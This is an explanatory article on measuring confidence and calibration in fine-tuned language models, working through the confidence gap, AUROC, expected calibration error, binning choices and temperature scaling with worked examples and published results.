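# Calibrated self-knowledge in fine-tuned models: what the confidence gap and expected calibration error show

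## What confidence means in a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, usually on examples of a single task. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to classify summaries of research ideas as exceptional, strong, fair or limited. The model labels one summary "exceptional" with probability 0.92 and another "fair" with probability 0.34. The developer wants to know whether the first label is more likely to be right than the second, and whether labels with a probability of 0.92 are right about 92 times in 100.

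Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, fine-tuned several models to predict, from a short research pitch alone, which of four journal tiers had published the corresponding article. They compare the models' confidence to that of a skilled reviewer who can say "I'm sure" or "I'm guessing", and they propose that people review the uncertain cases. Confidence here is the model's probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is correct.

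Developers and users want such a number so that a person can take over when it is low and a model writing prose can hedge when it is unsure. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask for "calibrated uncertainty" and for a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

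### How training produces probabilities

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training therefore adjusts the model's probabilities from the start.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps this penalty but trains the model on examples that pair an input with the output the developer wants. Gong and colleagues used 2,094 to 5,593 examples per academic field. Each example paired a pitch with a single label token, and only that token counted towards the penalty. Their starting models included two Qwen3 models that had already been instruction-tuned, so "before fine-tuning" does not always mean that a model has had only pretraining.

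In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole answer, a scoring procedure rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rating is a proxy for human judges' preferences. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the rating comes from that check. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for such cases, in which the model answers the same prompt several times and training rewards each attempt relative to the others. A plain right-or-wrong rating does not take the model's probabilities into account, which is one reason the model's confidence can be quite different after different stages of training.

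### From scores to probabilities

Just before it answers, the model computes a score for every token it could produce next. The scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the scores of the four labels, *z*₁ to *z*₄, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

With invented scores, the two summaries from the opening case might look like this:

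| Label | Score, first summary | Probability | Score, second summary | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exceptional | 4.0 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| strong | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| fair | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| limited | −0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

For the first summary, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.72, 1.35 and 0.67. Dividing 54.6 by their sum, 59.3, gives a probability of 0.92. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all four would not change the probabilities.

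The four probabilities sum to 1, so their average is 0.25, and the largest cannot be below the average. A model that chooses its most probable label therefore always assigns that label at least 0.25, and assigns exactly 0.25 only when all four probabilities are equal. The 0.34 in the example is 0.09 above this minimum. Taken at face value, it also means that the label is more likely wrong than right. The minimum would be 0.5 with two labels and 0.1 with ten.

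This floor holds only if the softmax covers just the four labels. A language model's softmax covers its whole vocabulary, so a little probability can fall on tokens that are not labels. Evaluators often rescale the probabilities of the permitted tokens to sum to one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with the ten digits to read a confidence from the first decimal place the model is about to write.

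### Other sources of confidence

The obvious measure of a classifier's confidence is the probability of its chosen label. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the usual definition from before generative models. Confidence is harder to measure for free text. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36, and long answers get low probabilities just because they are long. Taking the cube root, because there are three tokens, corrects for length and gives 0.71. It does not correct for different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", which split the probability between them.

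Alternatively, an evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence alongside its answer, for example as "80%" or "highly likely". This works even when the provider hides token probabilities, and it is what users see. But the model generates this statement as text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

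Evaluators can also ask the model the same question repeatedly, say 20 times, and take the share of samples that match a given answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) lists this method under its common name, self-consistency. It would add nothing for the four-class model, where a label with probability 0.34 would turn up in about 7 of 20 samples and more samples would only bring the share closer to the softmax probability. The method is useful for free text, because the evaluator can count differently worded answers as one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly ten times the computation or more. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model with a firm misconception may give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

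To measure P(True), the evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "True". This reduces judging a free-text answer to a choice between two tokens, so the softmax probability can again be used as the confidence.

The remaining method estimates confidence from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, rather than from its output. A researcher records the activations for a set of answers already marked right or wrong, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the marks. The probe's output serves as the confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance on the same items where small models' stated percentages were close to worthless. Because the researcher supplied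 the marks, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when answering.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating these signals as interchangeable. The same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse, so a figure for a model's "confidence" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how they measured it.

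### Before the answer and after it

The right confidence also depends on whether the model states it before or after an attempt. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Before any one attempt, the best available confidence is 0.6, because nothing yet distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. After each attempt, an ideal judge could inspect the reasoning and answer, and its confidence would be close to 1 for the six successes and close to 0 for the four failures. Finlay and colleagues write the first quantity as *P*(*c* = 1 | *x*), the probability of a correct answer given only the prompt *x*, and the second as *P*(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), which is also conditioned on the reasoning *z* and the answer *ŷ*. They trained models to state both, using the share of successful attempts at the prompt as the target for the first and the correctness of the particular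 attempt as the target for the second.

Most methods measure confidence after the model answers. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) groups probes, stated numbers and agreement across samples as "answer-first" methods. In the four-class model, there is almost no difference between measuring confidence before and after the answer. The model writes no reasoning, and if it always outputs its most probable label, the item determines the label, so seeing the label adds no information.

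### Calibration and discrimination

A weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them and her other forecasts match the observed frequencies equally well. A single day can't show whether she is calibrated, because neither rain nor a dry day would be surprising after a 70% forecast.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. They lack discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one. Her discrimination is perfect, but her calibration is very poor because it never rains after an 80% forecast. People who learn this pattern can still plan by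 her forecasts if they don't take the numbers literally. A good forecaster has both calibration and discrimination. Over 350 days in the same town, 105 of them wet, he might say 80% on 100 days, of which 80 are wet, and 10% on the other 250, of which 25 are wet.

A language model's confidence is a forecast of whether its own answer is correct. The four-class model is calibrated if about 92% of the labels with confidence near 0.92 are right, about 34% of those near 0.34 are right, and so on. It discriminates if right labels tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

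Two confidence signals from the same model can discriminate almost equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the probabilities a forecasting language model states with those from a probe on its activations. With either signal, a randomly drawn correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one about 76% of the time. But the stated probabilities were too high in the upper half of the scale. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%, while the probe's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies.

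### Early studies, 2022 and 2023

Much of this vocabulary comes from two studies of models that are now several generations old. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, mainly studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the answer is a single token, as in the four-class case. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. For open questions, the team tested P(True), which tended to stay near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt. With 20 examples, its calibration became reasonably good. On short answers, showing the model several of its own samples first also helped.

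Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", is the model's confidence, before answering, that it knows the answer. The team drew 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The larger models' P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task. It still responded sensibly to context. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, adding the relevant Wikipedia article raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%.

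Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model, so they compared two models, A and B, with different pretraining data. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore reflected something specific to each model, but the effect was small.

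They also looked briefly at models after RLHF, whose probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated. Temperature scaling, in this case dividing the scores by 2.5 before the softmax, largely fixed this on three tests. The same division would change the 0.92 in the opening case to 0.59 and the 0.34 to 0.29, without changing either label.

By 2023 the most widely used models had all gone through RLHF, and many providers withheld token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models could state their confidence instead. The researchers put trivia, science and common-misconception questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, and estimated the answer probabilities from ten samples per question. They mainly measured expected calibration error, which is roughly the average distance between confidence and accuracy. For ChatGPT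 on trivia, the error was 0.140 with the sampled probabilities, 0.164 with a version of P(True), and 0.068 with a stated number. On science questions, a single stated number reduced the error only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.065.

Tian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes probability towards the preferred answer instead of spreading it according to how often each answer is right. In most of their comparisons, the confidence that models stated as a number was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Claude 1 was an exception on the science questions, with a calibration error of 0.265 for its single stated numbers and 0.216 for its sampled probabilities.

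## The confidence gap between right and wrong answers

The confidence gap is the simplest measure of discrimination. An evaluator sorts a model's answers into right and wrong, averages the confidence within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If the model gave *n*₁ right answers and *n*₀ wrong ones, and *c*ᵢ is its confidence in answer *i*, the gap is

$$G=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{right}}c_i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{wrong}}c_i$$

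A positive gap means the model is more confident, on average, when it is right. The gap equals 1 only if every right answer has confidence 1 and every wrong answer has confidence 0. For the four-class model, the gap can be at most 0.75, because the confidence in its chosen label never falls below 0.25. Gong and colleagues report a gap for each of eight academic fields.

Here are ten invented labels from such a model, in order of confidence. The last column will be needed for the significance test.

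| Confidence | Label | For right labels: wrong labels with lower confidence (ties count ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | right | 4 |
| 0.85 | right | 4 |
| 0.81 | wrong | |
| 0.77 | right | 3 |
| 0.66 | right | 3 |
| 0.58 | right | 3 |
| 0.55 | wrong | |
| 0.42 | right | 1½ |
| 0.42 | wrong | |
| 0.34 | wrong | |

The six right labels have a mean confidence of 0.70 and the four wrong ones 0.53, so the gap is 0.17. The mean confidence over all ten labels is 0.63 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.03. Adding 0.05 to every confidence would raise the overconfidence to 0.08 but leave the gap at 0.17.

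### Older forms of the measure

The same subtraction appears in research on human forecasters. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, split the Brier score into several parts. The score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. One part, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, "indexes the heart of forecasting skill". It equals *G* × *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of occasions on which the event happened. On a graph with outcomes along the bottom and forecasts up the side, a line from the mean forecast at 0 to the mean forecast at 1 rises by *G*, so the measure is often called the slope.

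Yates tried the method on 38 students and faculty members who forecast 20 college basketball games. Their average gap between games the home team won and games it lost was 0.074. The person with the best Brier score had a gap of 0.280, and the person with the worst had a gap of −0.075. Two people gave the same probability for every game, so their gaps were zero.

Yates also considered general-knowledge questions, where the event being judged is "my indicated answer is correct", as it is for a language model. Yates found it hard to imagine how anyone could separate their right and wrong answers perfectly without knowing the answers. This is clearly impossible with two options, since a person who knew that their choice was wrong would switch to the other, but with four options someone can know that a guess is poor without knowing a better answer.

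In 2009 the statistician Tue Tjur proposed the same difference as a measure of how well a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, explains its data. Tjur called it the coefficient of discrimination. The Stat-Ease software manual page *Tjur R-Squared* gives its range as 0 to 1. For a language model, the difference can be negative, because the model's confidence may be higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

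Psychologists who study metacognition, or people's knowledge of their own knowledge, also use the gap. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, calls it ΔConf and compares it with 16 other measures. To test their validity, Rahnev lowered the confidence of a few right answers and raised that of a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. The gap was also the most stable measure from one day to the next, but only with enough data. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between days, it scored 0.39 when computed from 50 answers and 0.75 from 400.

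### The Mann-Whitney test and AUROC

A gap of 0.17 over ten answers could easily be due to chance. Evaluators usually check this with the Mann-Whitney U test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the confidences. They pair every right answer with every wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied and 0 otherwise, and *U* is the total. The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and the last column of the table adds up to *U* = 18.5.

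If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, every set of four labels out of the ten would be equally likely to be the wrong ones, and *U* would average 12. There are 210 ways to choose four labels from ten, and 39 of them give a *U* at least as far from 12 as the observed 18.5. The p-value is therefore 39/210, or about 0.19. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so ten labels are too few to rule out chance.

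Dividing *U* by the number of pairs gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{U}{n_1 n_0}=\frac{18.5}{24}=0.77$$

The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A user who accepts only labels with confidence above 0.60 accepts four of the six right labels and one of the four wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right labels accepted against the share of wrong labels accepted at every possible threshold, and the area under it is again 0.77. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer this area to simple correlations because a general tendency towards high or low confidence does not affect it.

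A small p-value is evidence that a gap exists, not that the gap is large. If each of the ten labels occurred 100 times, the gap would still be 0.17 and the AUROC 0.77, but the p-value would fall far below one in a billion. With 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong answers, even an AUROC of 0.52 gives a p-value of about 0.0005, although confidence orders only 52 pairs in 100 correctly. In the basketball forecasts, the average gap of 0.074 was significant at p < 0.0001, but Yates thought it had little practical importance, and only four of the 38 people had a gap that differed significantly from zero.

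### Spread, difficulty and confident errors

The gap also depends on how much of the scale the model uses, because it cannot exceed the distance between the highest and lowest confidence. The weather forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one has a gap of only 0.10 but an AUROC of 1. Moving every confidence in the table halfway towards 0.25 would halve the gap to 0.085 and leave the AUROC at 0.77. A model with a smaller gap than another may therefore rank its answers just as well.

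Yates's covariance makes the dependence explicit. Dividing it by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation, and rearranging gives

$$G=\frac{r\,s}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

where *r* is the correlation between confidence and correctness, *s* is the standard deviation of the confidences and *a* is now the model's accuracy. In the table, *r* is 0.43, *s* is 0.19 and *a* is 0.6. When *s* is close to zero, the gap has to be small too. Statisticians call this restricted range.

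The gap also depends on the difficulty of the task. If someone guesses at random between two options, their confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In Rahnev's data, people's gaps were much larger on easier versions of the same task, by 1.81 standard deviations on average. Artificially raising people's confidence ratings also tended to increase the gap, by 0.54 standard deviations. A larger gap after fine-tuning could therefore partly reflect higher accuracy or a different use of the confidence scale. AUROC only partly solves this problem, because it also rose strongly on easier tasks.

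Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model makes ten errors, eight with confidence 0.30 and two with confidence 0.95. Their mean confidence is 0.43, so the gap is the same as if all ten had confidence 0.43. But a user who accepts every answer with confidence above 0.90 would accept two of the errors in the first case and none in the second. Even in the small table, the wrong label at 0.81 has higher confidence than four of the six right ones.

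### Easy and hard topics

A gap can come entirely from differences between topics. Suppose a model answers ten questions on an easy topic and ten on a hard one:

| Topic | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Mean, right | Mean, wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | four at 0.9, four at 0.7 | one at 0.9, one at 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Hard | one at 0.5, one at 0.3 | four at 0.5, four at 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
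| Both together | | | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Within each topic, confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over all 20 answers, the gap is 0.24 and the AUROC is 0.80. The whole gap arises because the model is more confident on the easy topic, which accounts for 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. Multiplying the 0.40 difference in mean confidence between the topics by this 0.60 difference in shares gives 0.24.

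That may be enough for a user deciding which of the 20 answers to check, since they can start with the hard topic. But the confidence doesn't help someone who works only on the hard topic, and a simple rule like "be less sure about that topic" would produce the same gap. An evaluator can compute the gap separately for each topic to see whether confidence also distinguishes right from wrong answers within a topic.

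The same thing can happen with individual questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example of two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. Only one response to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes a separate measure of discrimination within questions, because its method uses confidence to choose between several answers to the same question, and a score that reflects only the question's difficulty can't help with that choice.

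Experiments with people have shown this effect. Many studies continually adjust a task's difficulty so that each participant gets about the same share right. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found that this inflated AUROC and several other measures compared with using a single level of difficulty. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that people find it easier to assign high confidence to right choices and low confidence to wrong ones when some trials are objectively easier than others.

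### The gap in recent language models

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, measured the gap on five sets of factual questions before and after training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to state its confidence. Before training, the model's mean stated confidence was 0.928 on right answers and 0.837 on wrong ones, a gap of 0.091. It gave 89% of its wrong answers a confidence above 0.7. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly found no clear difference between the distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers to four-option questions.

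The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with stated confidence when the answer was right and fell with it when the answer was wrong. Afterwards, the gap was positive on all five sets, but its size varied:

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence, right | Mean confidence, wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 0.704 | 0.343 | 0.361 |
| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 0.534 | 0.293 | 0.241 |
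| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 0.545 | 0.329 | 0.216 |
| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 0.389 | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 0.581 | 0.426 | 0.155 |

The 0.091 figure covers all five sets together, so it should be compared with a pooled gap after training. Weighting the means in the table by the numbers of right and wrong answers gives a pooled gap of about 0.26, nearly three times as large. The average gap within the sets is 0.23, so differences between the sets account for only a small part of the pooled gap.

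Some of the increase could come from the model using more of the confidence scale. But the correlation between its stated confidence and its success rate over repeated attempts at a question also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52, and stretching the scale would not change that correlation. The model had therefore become better at telling questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Its confidence also varied less between attempts at the same question, with the average standard deviation falling from 0.121 to 0.062. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better judgments about questions rather than about individual answers.

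The means leave out a good deal here too. Mean confidence on wrong answers was 0.306 after training, but almost no wrong answer had a confidence near that. About 65% were at 0.3 or below, 31% were between 0.5 and 0.7, and 4% were higher still. In a separate test on 500 questions, Guo and colleagues compared two versions of the training. When the model stated its confidence as a decimal, the gap was 0.330 and they counted 3.0% of the errors as overconfident. When it used a whole number, the gap was 0.611, but 25.5% of the errors were overconfident. The format with the larger gap had over eight times the rate of overconfident errors, so the gap alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

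Restricted range is most obvious in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026). Lee showed six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence in each match. Lee chose texts that run against stereotype, with the most formal answer by the youngest writer. With only three texts, the study is weak evidence of how well these models judge age in general, but it does show how their stated confidence behaves over hundreds of repetitions of one task.

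Lee reports correlations rather than gaps, but the formula above converts them. The accuracies and gaps below are approximate and follow from Lee's figures for four versions of the task:

| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.06 | 73% | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 22% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 28% | −0.05 |
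| Grok 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 34% | −0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 87% | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.13 | 68% | 0.00 |

No model's average confidence differed by more than about 0.05 between right and wrong matches, while the models' overall averages differed by up to 0.26. A stated confidence of 0.88 was therefore a better clue to which model had produced the answer than to whether the answer was right. Lee concludes that DeepSeek V4's confidence carried almost no information about individual answers because it hardly varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence varied almost as little, but was significantly higher on wrong answers. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, sending the least confident answers to a human reviewer would have meant checking more of the right ones.

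Pooling all six models would also be misleading here. The pooled gap would be about −0.07, further from zero than any single model's gap, mainly because two of the three most confident models were also the least accurate.

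## Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers with similar confidence. A developer can't use the confidence gap to check whether labels with a confidence of 0.92 are right about 92 times in 100, because the gap stays the same when every confidence rises by 0.05.

The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, or bins, and sorts the answers into them by confidence. For each bin, the evaluator works out the mean confidence and the accuracy (the share of answers that are right) and takes the distance between the two. ECE is the average of these distances, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

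$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten with confidence 0.6, of which six are right:

| Bin | Answers | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Distance |
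|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.00 = 0.10.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each bin is a point, and a perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. In the example, one point is on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6) and the other is at (0.9, 0.7), which is 0.20 below it. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. ECE is the weighted average of the points' vertical distances from the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show the weights, so a bin with three answers looks as important as one with 300 unless the evaluator also plots how many answers each bin contains.

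ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. If the first ten answers had a confidence of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and seven were still right, the ECE would again be 0.10, but the model would be underconfident. Evaluators can show the direction by also reporting mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of that difference, so in Lee's test with handwritten exam answers, it was at least about 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.19 for Claude Fable 5. These lower bounds are similar, but Gemini was overconfident and Claude was underconfident, so a user would have to adjust Gemini's confidence down and Claude's up.

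### Origin and temperature scaling

*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced ECE to compare methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities after training. It used ten bins and classifiers with two possible outcomes. It also defined the maximum calibration error as the largest distance in any bin, which is 0.20 in the example above.

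Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made the measure widely known with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They applied it, using 15 bins, to the probability that image and document classifiers gave their chosen class. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a 110-layer network. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

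Their preferred correction was temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues later used on models after RLHF. Dividing the scores by a temperature *T* gives these probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on examples the model did not train on. The model itself doesn't change, and its chosen labels stay the same because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest.

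If the twenty answers in the example came from questions with two options, the best temperature would be about 2.44. It would change the confidence of 0.9 to 0.71 and the confidence of 0.6 to 0.54, and reduce the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.035. The first group would then be almost perfectly calibrated, but the second, which was perfect before, would be underconfident by 0.06, because the same temperature applies to both groups. The ECE would probably be higher than 0.035 on new answers, because the temperature was chosen to fit these twenty.

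Even so, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the method reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. On most of the image sets, it did better than methods with many more adjustable numbers. On one set of news articles, it increased the ECE from 0.85% to 0.91%. The researchers suggested that the choice of bins or how they split the data might have affected such small values.

### How the bins affect the result

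The ten labels in the previous section's table show how much the bins can matter. Their confidences and their correctness are the same in every row below:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.03 |
| Two bins of equal width | 0.03 |
| Five bins of equal width | 0.15 |
| Ten bins of equal width | 0.19 |
| Five bins of two labels each | 0.24 or 0.28 |
| Ten bins of one label each | 0.39 |

The fifth row has two values because one right label and one wrong label tie at 0.42, and the ECE depends on which one goes into the higher bin. In the last row, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model would seem badly calibrated.

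Wide bins have the opposite problem, because errors inside them can cancel. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains ten answers with confidence 0.89, seven of them right, and ten with confidence 0.81, all of them right. The mean confidence is 0.85 and so is the accuracy, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. Splitting it at 0.85 reveals an error of 0.19 in each half. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can hide error but not add it. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49.

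This also happens in practice. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but with more bins it was at least twice as high. Their main experiment used a version of calibration error that squares the distances, but they found the same pattern with ECE.

Evaluators also have to choose between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers. Neural networks often give most of their answers a confidence close to 1. With equal-width bins, most answers then fall into the top bin, which hides differences between, say, 0.91 and 0.99, and the lower bins may contain only a few answers each. Bins with equal numbers of answers are narrower where answers are more common. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use ten such bins for language models. There is no generally agreed number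 of bins, and *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* describes the choice as typically arbitrary.

The usual ECE checks only the probability of the chosen label. For the summary that the four-class model labels "fair" with probability 0.34, it leaves out the 0.28 for "strong". A developer who also wants to use the 0.28 needs a measure that checks the probabilities of each class separately. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that gives the highest probability to a benign tumor but 10% to an aggressive cancer. A doctor would want the 10% to be accurate too.

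### The sampling floor

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost always has an ECE above zero on a finite test. Suppose such a model gives 200 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that its true accuracy is 0.6 in every bin. In practice, a calibrated model's true accuracy would differ from bin to bin.

Each bin has 20 answers, of which 12 should be right. By chance, the number will often be 10 or 14 instead. The standard deviation of the observed accuracy in a bin is

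$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{20}}\approx0.110$$

In a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The observed accuracy in each bin will therefore be about 0.087 away from the true accuracy on average. ECE takes absolute distances, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and the average over all ten bins is still about 0.087.

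With *a* for the true accuracy and *M* for the number of bins that contain answers, the general formula for this case is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,M}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 0.6, it gives these values:

| Answers | Occupied bins | Answers per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 12 | 0.113 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 0.087 |
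| 200 | 3 | 67 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.012 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many answers. The floor is also lower when the answers occupy fewer bins, which happens when a model's confidence varies little. High accuracy lowers the floor too. With 200 answers in ten bins and an accuracy of 0.9 in each, it is about 0.05.

The floor makes tests of different sizes hard to compare. Two perfectly calibrated models, one tested on 120 answers and the other on 200, would differ in ECE by 0.026 on average in the idealized case. An evaluator also cannot subtract the floor from every result, because the bias is greatest when the model is well calibrated. If the true distance in a bin is 0.30, chance will increase the observed distance about as often as it reduces it, and the two effects will mostly cancel.

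Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulated models whose true calibration they knew. In one simulation, they gave a perfectly calibrated model the same spread of confidences as a real image classifier and drew a million samples of 200 answers each. With the usual 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was consistently well above zero.

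### Comparing the result with a simulated model

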